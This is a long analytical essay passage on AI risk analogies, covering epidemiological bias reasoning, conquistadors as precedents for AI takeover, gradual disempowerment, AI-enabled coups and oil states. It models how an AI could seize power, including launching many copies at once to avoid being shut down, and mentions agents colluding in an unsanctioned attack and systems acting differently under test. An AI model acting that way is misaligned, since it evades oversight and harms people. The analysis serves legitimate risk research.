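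Manheim accepted that ideal reasoners could keep the similarities and differences apart, but he did not think people were doing so. He was happy with specific comparisons, such as that COVID-19 taught us to intervene early against something that grows exponentially. He strongly opposed general ones, such as that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. The differences he pointed out weaken that conclusion about regulation. Laboratory rules work partly because careless researchers may infect themselves, and an AI developer who ignores a safety rule runs no comparable personal risk. The same differences strengthen the conclusion that AI could cause a catastrophe, since they mean that AI has more ways to do harm and that there are fewer defences against it.

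By the end, Manheim and Byrnes nearly agreed. Manheim suggested the title "Biorisk is Often an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk", which Byrnes thought was an improvement. They still seemed to disagree about how much people can learn from a comparison that others use carelessly, but that question is about audiences and does not affect whether a given difference strengthens or weakens the case for risk.

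Barnett goes further and wants people to largely stop relying on analogies about AI. He notes that speakers choose them selectively. One person compared raising an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may tear your face off when it grows up, and Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He recommends detailed arguments about AI itself. The test partly supports him, because anyone who can name the mechanism and trace every path already has much of the argument he wants. The precedent still adds evidence that the mechanism has worked at least once, and a rough idea of how often. Barnett calls his own forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, but one reader replied that it also depends on comparisons, though less openly.

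### How epidemiologists give a flaw a direction

Almost every study of human health falls short of an ideal experiment in some way, so reviewers who threw out every flawed study, as Barnett would discard most analogies, would have very little evidence left. Guidance from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, advises reviewers to work out the direction and likely size of each bias instead of merely noting that it is present. In *Incorporating bias assessments into evidence synthesis*, Berrington de González, DeBono and colleagues warn that reviewers who excluded every study that found a hazard despite a bias towards finding none would lose a good deal of information about the hazard.

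Guyatt and colleagues give an example in which a flaw supports the result. A review pooled randomised trials of adding the drug primaquine to a malaria treatment. Patients who received primaquine had 0.79 times the odds of side effects of those who did not. Doctors knew who was getting primaquine, which counts as a flaw because it can distort their judgement. But doctors who know that a patient is taking an extra drug are more inclined to blame it for the patient's symptoms, so the flaw would have made primaquine look more harmful than it was. Since primaquine still did not look harmful, the reviewers did not lower their rating of the evidence for this flaw.

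The direction of this bias does not reduce the uncertainty from chance, however. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.42, so the trials could not rule out that primaquine raises the odds of side effects by about 40%.

A flaw can also count against a result, and sometimes we can calculate by how much. In one study, workers exposed to diesel exhaust died of lung cancer 1.40 times as often as the general population. *Risk assessment of diesel exhaust and lung cancer* examined how much of this excess smoking could explain, on the assumption that 47.1% of the workers smoked and 40.9% of the general population did. If smokers get lung cancer R times as often as non-smokers, a group in which a share s smokes will have 1 + s(R − 1) times the rate of a group without smokers. With R = 14, the lowest value that the researchers considered, this gives:

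- Workers: 1 + 0.471 × 13 = 7.12
- General population: 1 + 0.409 × 13 = 6.32

Smoking alone would therefore make the workers' rate 7.12 / 6.32 = 1.13 times as high. Dividing 1.40 by 1.13 gives 1.24, so the excess that diesel might explain falls from 40% to 24%. With R = 19, the highest value, the result is almost the same.

If the two smoking rates were the other way round, with fewer smokers among the workers, the same calculation would raise 1.40 to about 1.58. The criticism that the study did not account for smoking would be true either way, but whether it weakens or strengthens the case against diesel depends on which group smoked more. *Adjustment for tobacco smoking and alcohol consumption by simultaneous analysis* compared real lung cancer rates across occupations before and after adjusting for smoking and drinking. If the adjusted figures were correct, the original ones ranged from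 50% too low to 62% too high.

If a study finds a hazard and every important bias would tend to hide it, Berrington de González and colleagues consider a formal analysis of the combined biases unnecessary for identifying the hazard. *Rating the quality of a body of evidence*, a review of systems for grading research, found that the four systems built on the GRADE approach, which Guyatt and colleagues use, even allow reviewers to raise their rating of observational studies when all plausible remaining biases would have shrunk the observed effect. This reasoning is a form of a fortiori argument, and as in Horty's model, one important bias in the other direction is enough to defeat it.

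Two estimates biased in opposite directions can also put bounds on the true value. Studies that followed people over time and asked them about their diet found that those who ate the most red meat were 1.27 times as likely to develop colorectal cancer as those who ate the least. Crude questionnaires blur the difference between the two groups, so this figure is probably too low. Other studies asked cancer patients what they used to eat and found a ratio of 1.36, which is probably too high, because patients may overreport meat after their diagnosis. If both biases run in the assumed directions, the true ratio lies between 1.27 and 1.36.

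Precedents for AI could set lower and upper bounds on a probability in the same way. An a fortiori argument already gives a lower bound, and a precedent that favoured the conclusion more than AI does in every relevant respect would give an upper bound. Most debates about AI use only one precedent, so they give at most one of these bounds.

All of this depends on getting the directions right, which reviewers often can't do. In a table of studies on opium and bladder cancer, Berrington de González and colleagues mark some biases with a left-pointing arrow, meaning a downward bias, and others with a two-headed arrow, meaning the direction is uncertain. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias*, a guide for reviews in environmental science, recommends stating the expected direction where possible but tells review teams not to make an uninformed guess.

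Guesses about direction are also likely to be biased. *Assessing risk of bias in toxicological studies* reports that flaws in a study tend to push its result towards what the researchers expect or want. For instance, animal experiments with a high risk of bias in assigning animals to groups reported effects about 30% larger than properly randomised ones. People who assign directions to the differences between AI and a precedent usually have a preferred conclusion too. If neither a mechanism nor any past case supports a direction, the difference belongs with Keynes's unknown features, which lower confidence in the argument without counting for either side.

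## Do AI's speed and copyability make the conquistadors a more alarming precedent?

Speed and copyability can strengthen an argument from conquest only if they bear on how the conquerors won, and scholars still disagree about how the Spaniards won. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, set out the argument years before he co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Besides the two Spaniards he discussed Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade there. Kokotajlo gave these figures:

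| Commander | European soldiers | What he took | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 on landing in 1519, about 1,000 at the final siege in 1521 | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors at the siege |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 on arrival in 1532 | The Inca Empire, which was larger | Some Inca generals and a puppet emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Strategic ports, by 1513 | Allies from local conflicts |

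He concluded from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, technology and cunning only somewhat better than its enemies', little knowledge of the place it is invading, and infighting.

He concluded only that a takeover by a small AI system in mildly favourable circumstances "isn't as implausible" as people sometimes think. He was arguing against the view that anyone who wants to take over the world must first have more power than everyone else combined. The three conquests are counterexamples to that view, though he said they prove nothing about AI.

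Kokotajlo also denied that he had picked three lucky exceptions. All three men came from the same part of Europe within a generation, and he saw few failures beside their successes. The record is a little more mixed. Cortés led the third Spanish expedition to reach Mexico, and the first two conquered nothing, though they may not have been trying to. The Spaniards also took far longer to subdue the Maya, who had no single emperor to take hostage.

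### How small was the small force?

Kokotajlo worked from encyclopedia articles and warned readers that he was no historian. Ross Hassig (2016), in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, gives figures from the original Spanish and indigenous accounts. Cortés had about 450 men and marched inland with about 300, leaving the rest on the coast. In September 1519 they fought the Tlaxcalans, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades but were now losing to them. Within three weeks Cortés had lost more than 45 Spaniards and nearly run out of food. Hassig thinks a little more fighting would have destroyed the expedition.

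The Tlaxcalans offered an alliance instead. The Tlaxcalan and Aztec armies used similar weapons and tactics, so neither could easily break the other's lines. Spanish crossbows and guns could open a gap for the much larger Tlaxcalan forces to attack through. Cortés reported the alliance as his own victory.

Hassig estimates that three columns began the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allies. The total of 60,000 to 75,000 allies is below Kokotajlo's range. Kokotajlo's figure of about 1,000 Spaniards is better supported. The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), quotes Cortés's own count from April 1521, which comes to roughly 900. On Hassig's estimate, Spaniards made up no more than one per cent of the besieging army, and he thinks indigenous leaders probably commanded it.

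The archaeologist David Carballo, in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), calls the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire a "blatant falsehood". The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, also rejects the idea that a few Spaniards brought down great empires at stunning speed. Kokotajlo included the Spaniards' allies in his account and gave diplomacy much of the credit. Still, the allies matter here as the palace guard mattered to the five hundred soldiers who seized a capital. The armies that met at Tenochtitlan were much closer in size than the thousands-to-one odds that come from comparing 500 men with several million people. Kokotajlo puts the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000.

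However, the Spaniards ended up ruling their Tlaxcalan allies. Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone, so Tlaxcala had reason to expect something similar from Spain. Tlaxcala spent the rest of the century pressing for partial self-government. What happened in Mexico is still alarming, because a few hundred outsiders joined one side of an existing war and dominated both sides within a few years. But it is not an example of a small army beating a large one.

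### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett thought that Kokotajlo had the wrong cause and that disease explained the conquests. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other diseases to which Native Americans had no immunity, and Barnett cited estimates that these eventually killed 90% or more of the population. On the account he followed, smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also noted that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African societies were no better armed than the Aztecs. He said this was because Africans already had immunity to these diseases. If he is right, the conquests are a reason to worry about engineered pandemics but little evidence of what a clever strategist could do.

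Kokotajlo replied that Afonso's campaigns took place in Asia, where disease did not help him. Barnett answered that Afonso had taken ports rather than civilisations, and that successful campaigns of that kind are common in history.

The other reply was that disease doesn't make the conquest much less surprising. Suppose a force with a small advantage can take over a region 10,000 times its size. If disease killed 90% of the people there, the force still took over a region 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising. Barnett objected that a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people is much less than a tenth as strong, because its chain of command has collapsed. Another reader suggested that the two men were disagreeing about whether such a loss reduces a society's power by 90% or by something like 99.9%. If it is 99.9%, the ratio falls from 10,000 to 10, which leaves much less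 to explain.

In response to Barnett and others, Kokotajlo added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books and said his original claims had been correct. One of the books seems to have been William Prescott's account from the 1840s. The review essay *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* describes newer histories that draw on texts in indigenous languages and set aside popular explanations based on technology and disease.

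The dates settle part of the dispute over Mexico. Cortés made his alliance with Tlaxcala in September 1519 and entered Tenochtitlan that November. Its people drove him out on the night of 30 June 1520. Smallpox reached the area around the capital only in October, according to Hassig, so it cannot explain how a few hundred men got into the city or took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage.

The smallpox epidemic may well explain part of what came next. Hassig estimates that it killed about 40% of the people of central Mexico within a year. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, examined a claim that the epidemic had been mild, like those in Europe at the time, and concluded that the share of people who died was several times higher than in Europe but less than half.

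McCaa also describes effects of smallpox beyond the number of deaths. It killed Cuitlahuac, the ruler whose forces had driven the Spaniards out, after he had reigned for only eighty days. New rulers usually secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them, but Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time to do so, and Cortés won the towns over one by one. Smallpox also killed rulers on Cortés's side, including his strongest supporter in Tlaxcala. Cortés told the king of Spain that local leaders then asked him to choose replacements.

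These effects fit Barnett's point about the chain of command, although 40% is far below 90%. PBS's *How Smallpox Devastated the Aztecs* agrees with him that Cortés could not have taken the city without the epidemic. Townsend thinks the epidemic was arguably not decisive, because it weakened the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies.

The evidence from Peru is less clear. *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats the arrival of smallpox in the Andes before Pizarro as well documented, but *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions the standard account that it killed Huayna Capac. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports the first direct genetic evidence that the Spaniards brought smallpox to the Inca, but the date of the first major outbreak, which is what matters for Pizarro, is hard to establish.

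Kokotajlo was probably wrong to drop the caveat about disruption altogether. Even if Cortés could have won without smallpox, he could not have won without Tlaxcala's war against the Aztecs, which was also a disruption. But the caveat weakens the argument only slightly because, as Kokotajlo said in the debate, wars and rebellions are common enough that an attacker seldom has to wait long for one.

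### Why the cause decides which differences matter

According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall attributes the fall of the Aztecs to a combination of disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel. Kokotajlo adds strategy and diplomacy. Speed and copyability do quite different things depending on which of these did most of the work:

| Main cause | What an AI system would need in its place | What speed and copyability add |
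|---|---|---|
| Disease | An epidemic that spares it, as any human epidemic would | Little, unless many copies help to design the pathogen |
| Steel, horses and ships | Weapons or machines under its control | Nothing until it has them |
| Strategy and diplomacy | Better plans and more persuasive messages | A good deal |
| Local rivalries | People with a grievance who would accept its help | More offers, but no more grievances |

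Kokotajlo wrote that if he was mistaken and the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, then "the conclusion is even stronger", presumably because an AI system would not need to be cunning either. He overlooked that if cunning contributed less to the Spaniards' victory, something else contributed more. If that was horses and steel, which an AI system without a body lacks, the conquests are weaker evidence about AI than he thought.

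The table also shows why Barnett's objection matters. AI's ability to think quickly and copy itself is a very important difference from the conquistadors if strategy was the main cause of their success, but it hardly matters if the main cause was disease.

### Numbers

Cortés could not easily replace the men he lost. He had to wait for ships, and his largest reinforcement came by accident, when the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him and most of Narváez's men changed sides. An AI system that loses a copy can start another at once if it has computing power to spare.

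Extra copies would have helped the Spaniards most with listening and talking, where they were short of people. Townsend notes that Cortés had only one translator to follow events in a city of about a quarter of a million people, while Moctezuma's people could watch every Spaniard. An AI system with enough computing power could follow thousands of conversations at a time. The 30,000 or so agents working at Anthropic in August 2026 already outnumbered the men who landed with Cortés by more than sixty to one. But those agents were doing research and engineering, and Cortés needed most of his people to fight.

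Copyability strengthens the case that an AI system could out-plan or out-negotiate a government, but it does little to show that the system could hold a city. To block a causeway as a soldier can, a copy of a program must control something physical, such as a drone, a vehicle or a gate. A system with ten thousand copies and fifty drones can still fly only fifty drones. This would change if there were a large stock of armed machines that software could operate without a person at the controls.

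### Speed

Hassig's article suggests that the seasons and the need for ships held Cortés up, rather than slow thinking, so faster thinking might not have made him more dangerous. Most men in central Mexico were farmers, and the rains ran from about June to October. Large armies could take the field only after the harvest, from early December to early April, when there was food to spare and the roads had dried out. Cortés had to keep to the same calendar whenever he needed large allied forces. He also needed thirteen ships to fight on the lake around Tenochtitlan, and he could not launch them until 28 April 1521.

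Cortés fled Tenochtitlan on the night of 30 June 1520, and the city surrendered on 13 August 1521, about 408 days later. Suppose he and his allies spent a tenth of that time, or 41 days, only planning. If they had thought 50 times as fast, which is AI 2027's estimate for the systems in its scenario, the planning would have taken less than a day, but the campaign would still have taken about 368 days. In general, if a share f of a project is thinking and the thinking becomes s times faster, the project takes (1 − f) + f/s of its original time. If f is a tenth, faster thinking can't shorten the project by more than a tenth.

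AI's speed of thought only slightly strengthens the case for risk from a physical conquest. A modern attacker would not have to wait for a harvest, but would still have to wait for factories to make things and vehicles to cover ground.

Some contests, such as a break-in to a computer network or a campaign of forged messages, consist almost entirely of thinking and communicating. In these, f is close to 1, and a fast attacker may finish before anyone notices. The first Spanish ships appeared in 1517, and Moctezuma had the coast watched from then on, so his people had four years of warning before their city fell. They could not make good use of it, but a government with only an afternoon's warning could hardly respond at all. Defenders can run fast systems too, but whether that cancels the attacker's advantage depends on whether they have those systems ready.

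### Knowledge of the country

Kokotajlo counts ignorance among the handicaps that the conquistadors overcame. Cortés had heard only rumours of a rich empire and had to learn its politics on the way. An AI system trained on much of the world's writing starts with far more information about its opponents' laws, habits and quarrels, which strengthens the case for risk.

The defenders also know more now. Moctezuma's court kept careful records, and Townsend describes messengers arriving with reports of the Spaniards while others were leaving. Yet when Moctezuma asked priests and sages from across his realm to search their libraries for mentions of such people, they found almost nothing. The Spaniards knew roughly where they were because Europeans had printed books about the New World, but the Aztecs did not know where the Spaniards had come from. Nobody today is in the Aztecs' position with AI.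 People build the systems, test them and argue in public about whether they are dangerous, and they can also read about what happened to Moctezuma.

In the debate over disease, Kokotajlo suggested that advance knowledge of the visitors might partly explain why Japan escaped conquest in the 1850s. The Dutch had told the Japanese government that an American fleet was coming, and the man in charge kept well away from the Americans. Moctezuma and the Inca emperor Atahualpa both let the Spaniards come close enough to seize them. If being informed protected Japan, then our knowledge of AI weakens the case that AI could take over. That knowledge would protect us less if AI systems behave differently under test than in use, because researchers would be studying the wrong behaviour.

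### Infighting

Cortés had sailed without the governor's permission, Pizarro ended up in a civil war with other Spaniards, and Afonso's rivals at home had him demoted. Kokotajlo was astonished that they succeeded anyway, and he expected AI systems to coordinate well even while competing with each other.

Copies of one system have the same training, so there would probably be less rivalry among them than between Cortés and Narváez. METR, which investigated an incident at OpenAI, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and joined in an attack on another company's computers. This is evidence that agents can organise themselves without being told to. But they all came from one company, and their attack took place entirely on computers. Systems from competing companies may have no reason to cooperate, and even identical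 copies can work against each other if their instructions conflict.

Even if AI systems never quarrelled, it isn't obvious that such unity would have helped the Spaniards in Mexico. When Narváez landed in April 1520, Cortés had to leave the capital to deal with him. While he was away, his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, had his men slaughter unarmed people at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. More than 860 of them died in the flight that followed. The feud nearly destroyed the conquest, but it also brought most of the men in Cortés's enlarged army, and smallpox came to Mexico with Narváez's expedition. The reinforcements and the epidemic may have made the conquest possible. Nobody knows the size of these effects well enough to say whether the infighting helped or hurt the Spaniards overall.

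A copy of Cortés in Alvarado's place might not have done any better, since Cortés had massacred the king and hundreds of nobles at the nearby city of Cholula a few months earlier.

### Allies and physical force

Carballo says that Tlaxcala gave the Spaniards tens of thousands of warriors, local knowledge, food and shelter. To get this help, Cortés needed to be worth having as an ally, not to have more envoys. Townsend thinks Spanish technology kept the allies loyal. Spanish horsemen could burn a village before its warriors came back to defend it, and ships could bring more men and weapons without any obvious limit. When the Aztecs captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards during the siege, many allies withdrew. By Cortés's account, they came back after another ship landed with powder and crossbows.

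By running many copies, an AI system could make tailored offers to a great many potential allies at once, which would help if it lacked contacts but not if it had nothing worth offering. A system that could design weapons, move money or spy on a rival might have plenty to offer, and then copyability would strengthen the case for risk here as well. Whether it could do without allies altogether is a separate and more important question, because conquerors and rulers have always depended on people willing to work with them.

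AI compares worst with the conquistadors in physical force. According to Townsend, the Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground. Arrows did little against metal armour, and three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Several weeks into the campaign of 1521, Cortés was mourning the first of his men to die in it. Hassig, however, thinks the Spanish force that fought Tlaxcala was strong in defence but too small to attack. On either account, the Spaniards could fight with their bodies and weapons, which no program can do by itself.

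Kokotajlo answers that a takeover might need only better software, for instance to fly military drones, aim missile defences, break into computers or spread propaganda. The first two uses require that somebody has already built the weapons and connected them to the AI system. Governments may do that, and if they give AI direct control of many weapons, this difference will shrink or disappear. Until then, it weakens the case for risk.

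Cortés's conquest therefore doesn't provide an a fortiori argument that an AI system could seize a country by itself. It better supports the conclusion that an AI system that helped one side in a human conflict might end up with power over both. Kokotajlo imagined a similar case, in which the human followers of AI advisers win a war and then find that the advisers are in charge. The human side would supply the force, as Tlaxcala did for Cortés, so the AI's lack of a body would matter much less, and its advantages in planning and communication would be the relevant ones. The main weakness of the comparison is that the human side would know more about its ally than the Tlaxcalans knew about theirs.

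### Twenty tries

Copyability also affects how many times an attacker can try. Cortés lost most of his Spaniards in the flight from Tenochtitlan, and he could attack the city again only because Tlaxcala took him in. A failed attempt by one copy of an AI system may waste only some computing time.

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if an attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, twenty attempts all fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.64.

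Independence is a strong assumption for identical copies. If one copy fails because it looks for the password in the wrong place, the other nineteen will look there too. If all the copies succeed or fail for the same reason, the probability that at least one succeeds stays at 5%.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defences have a hole this system could exploit, and that each copy has a 50% chance of finding the hole if it exists. Each copy again has a 5% chance of success. Twenty copies will almost certainly find the hole if there is one, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 10%. Even a million copies cannot raise it above 10%, because there is a 90% chance that no hole exists.

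How much extra copies help also depends on what they are attempting. Twenty attempts to deceive twenty different officials may be fairly independent, since the officials differ even though the copies don't. But twenty copies that share one fleet of drones have only one attempt between them. Repeated tries therefore support conclusions about fraud and break-ins more than conclusions about conquest.

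Failed attempts also warn the defenders. Suppose that the copies try one at a time, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of leading the defenders to shut the whole system down. If the copies keep trying until one of these happens, the probability of eventual success is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, however many copies are waiting. Without the risk of a shutdown, success would be practically certain in the long run.

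The attacker could avoid that risk by launching all the attempts at once, before anyone can react. Speed and copyability reinforce each other in this case, but then no copy can learn from another's mistake.

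## What changes if AI can do without human cooperation?

Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, and every ruler since has needed soldiers, taxpayers and workers. All these people can refuse, and that possibility limits what those in charge can do. In October 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line carried out the order, but there was a public outcry, and Nixon left office within a year.

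Dependence on people also has slower effects. A government that needs taxes and recruits has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and willing to pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces much of modern government to this need. It cites South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in schools and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

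The history of tyranny is therefore a partly reassuring precedent. Past regimes committed atrocities, but they all relied on people who could stop obeying, and some fell when enough people did. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, we would lose that reassurance. Whether the danger would also grow depends on the conclusion being argued for, and two recent arguments reach very different ones.

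### Two conclusions from the same difference

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no person or AI system plots to bring this about. They argue that as AI becomes cheaper and better than people at one job after another, companies that insist on careful human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. As that share falls, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less to lose by ignoring their citizens.

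In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some necessities become unaffordable. In both, power passes to AI-run institutions, and perhaps to nobody in particular.

One objection is that people would notice and vote for something better. Kulveit and colleagues answer that remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. But the objection has some force. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work and no military service. Pensioners vote, and younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to explain why votes would become less effective.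 They suggest that elections may decide very little once politicians rely on AI to draft laws and tell them what the law is. That is possible, but they have less evidence for it than for the pressure on companies to replace workers.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. The most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. An executive could also build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later buys, or keep the most capable systems for private use. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

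| | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | People in general lose influence for good | A few people seize a state |
| Who would hold power | Institutions that AI systems run | AI executives, heads of state or officers |
| Whose refusal stops mattering | Workers and taxpayers | Soldiers, officials and fellow plotters |
| What would count against it | Income from human work holding up as AI spreads | Military AI systems that reliably refuse unlawful orders |

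Whether AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them can affect the two conclusions differently. If they do, they are less likely to seize power for themselves, but an owner who wants to seize power has better tools. If they don't, a plotter may still seize power with their help and then lose it to them. Davidson and colleagues think there is a risk of a coup in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every system follows its instructions, since the companies and governments giving the instructions would still face the same pressures.

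### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already depend less on their people than others. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives largely on payments from abroad, usually for oil, and only a few people are involved in producing that income. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a partial preview of AI's effects, as do Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, who want governments to tax the use of AI. If they are right, countries that receive more oil money should be less responsive to their citizens.

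Most of the evidence on autocracies supports this. Ross (2013) reviews dozens of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and finds that oil's most consistent political effect is to help autocratic governments survive. Of the countries that were authoritarian in 1960, or at independence if that came later, none with a high income from oil and gas had made a lasting transition to democracy by 2006. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil has a negative effect on democracy.

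Showing that oil causes autocracy is harder. An unstable country with little other industry will depend heavily on oil exports, so its politics may explain its dependence on oil instead of the reverse. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past, and the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or reversed. Ross and a co-author, Andersen, replied that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and kept profits that had gone to foreign companies. When they allowed for a different effect after 1980, the link reappeared in Haber and Menaldo's data. Ross is both a reviewer of this dispute and a party to it, but his explanation fits the mechanism, since governments could live on oil profits only once they received them.

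In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner think any curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may have helped new democracies last. Indonesia and Mexico were major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, and both became democracies around the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner also argue that the evidence from the small Gulf monarchies suffers from survivorship bias, because the states we can observe are not a fair sample of those that might have existed.

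As with oil, it matters who collects the money from AI. That money now goes mainly to companies, and Irwin and colleagues note that multinationals are good at recording their profits in low-tax countries. A government that can't tax those profits will not become a rentier state. As wages shrink, it will have less money, which makes it weaker but no more independent of its citizens. The oil precedent is therefore most relevant to countries whose governments own the leading AI companies or tax them effectively.

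Researchers also disagree about how oil keeps autocrats in power. The usual explanation is that a government with oil money can tax less and hand out more, so people make fewer demands of it. In an experiment in Indonesia's Blora district, a researcher led some participants to experience local government revenue as tax and others to experience it as a windfall. Those in the tax group did more to monitor their officials. Other theorists think oil makes holding office more valuable, so rulers fight harder to stay in power. If AI has the same effect, more people might attempt coups, and the attempts would be more likely to succeed.

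Ross adds that most other minerals, such as copper, don't seem to have the same effects as oil, and nobody has settled why. We therefore can't be sure that income from AI would behave like income from oil.

### Norway and the limits of the curse

Norway is a rich oil producer and a stable democracy. The political scientist Terry Karl attributed this to the strength and wealth of the Norwegian state before it found oil. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, point out that Norway is only one case and differs from countries such as Iran and Venezuela in many other ways. To separate the effect of institutions from those other differences, they studied about 950 Brazilian municipalities.

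A 1997 law gives Brazilian municipalities a share of the money from offshore oil. Each municipality's share depends on its location relative to the wells, its population and the world oil price, none of which a mayor can control. Most of these towns get no oil workers, so the oil affects their politics only through the budget. Bhavnani and colleagues found that the extra money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where institutions were weak. In those places, mayors used it to hire more public employees and spend more on their campaigns, and turnout rose. The researchers caution that other countries may differ.

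*The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries that found oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic when they found oil.

These exceptions weaken the case that AI income would undermine democracy, more so for the United States or Western Europe, where institutions are fairly strong, than for an autocracy. But strong institutions may protect a country less from AI than from oil, because courts, auditors and parliaments are made up of people, whom oil cannot replace. If a government used AI for much of the work of its courts and auditors, the country might lose the protection that these institutions gave Norway. Norway has also kept taxing its people heavily and saves much of its oil money in a fund, so its government never stopped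 needing taxpayers. A country with a large income from AI could do the same.

We can't learn from oil states what happens when a ruler needs no one, because their rulers all need many people. The Brazilian mayors used their windfall to win people's cooperation, and the Shah of Iran still depended on it. By the 1970s he had so much oil money that he could rule, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol put it, without an alliance with any independent social class. But in the autumn of 1978 the oil workers went on strike and production collapsed. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell.

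The Shah of Iran might have stayed in power if machines had pumped his oil and guarded his palace. The evidence from oil covers governments that need fewer taxpayers, and it suggests that AI would make autocracies harder to remove. No past government has done without workers and soldiers, so for that part of the difference we have only the mechanism. The mechanism makes it plausible that the difference strengthens the case for risk, but the size of the effect is unknown.

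Oil also raises incomes, which may favour democracy, and researchers disagree about whether this cancels out the harm. AI could make people richer too. Ross reports that the risk of civil war rises with oil wealth up to a point and then falls, apparently because very rich governments can buy off rebels and pay for more security. A government with a huge income from AI might therefore face fewer rebellions, even if its citizens had no say in how it ruled.

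### Soldiers who can refuse

Human soldiers make up their own minds, at least partly, while copies of one AI system will usually make the same decision, which helps some plotters and hinders others.

Suppose a plot needs the help of ten commanders, and each has a 0.8 probability of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If ten copies of one AI system hold these posts and all make the same choice, with the same 0.8 probability of agreeing, the chance is 80%.

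Suppose a plotter needs only one willing person, as Nixon did, and can ask three officials in turn. If each has a 50% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the three officials are copies of one system, the chance is only 50%, because if the first refuses, the others will too. Replacing people with identical copies therefore makes a plot less likely to succeed when it needs only one of them to obey, although it makes success more likely when all of them must.

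Most coups probably fall between these cases. Davidson and colleagues say that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. In an army of identical systems, the battalions that might stop a coup would make the same decision as those that join it.

The probability of refusal matters more than the number of copies, and with AI someone gets to choose it. Nobody can train every officer in an army to refuse an unlawful order, but developers can try to train a system to do so, and if they succeed, every copy will refuse. That would be a better safeguard than human conscience, which has often failed. Davidson and colleagues accept that there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law, but they worry that a head of state will also press for obedience. In one of their scenarios, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to obey both the law and the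 head of state, with no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

A plotter today also has to find out who would join, and asking the wrong officer can end the plot. Someone with private access to an AI system could test it with imaginary orders as often as they liked. Auditors could run the same tests, but only if they had access to the system and could tell whether its answers hid a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Using several providers would restore some of the independence that human officers have.

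### Past automation and the loss of comfort

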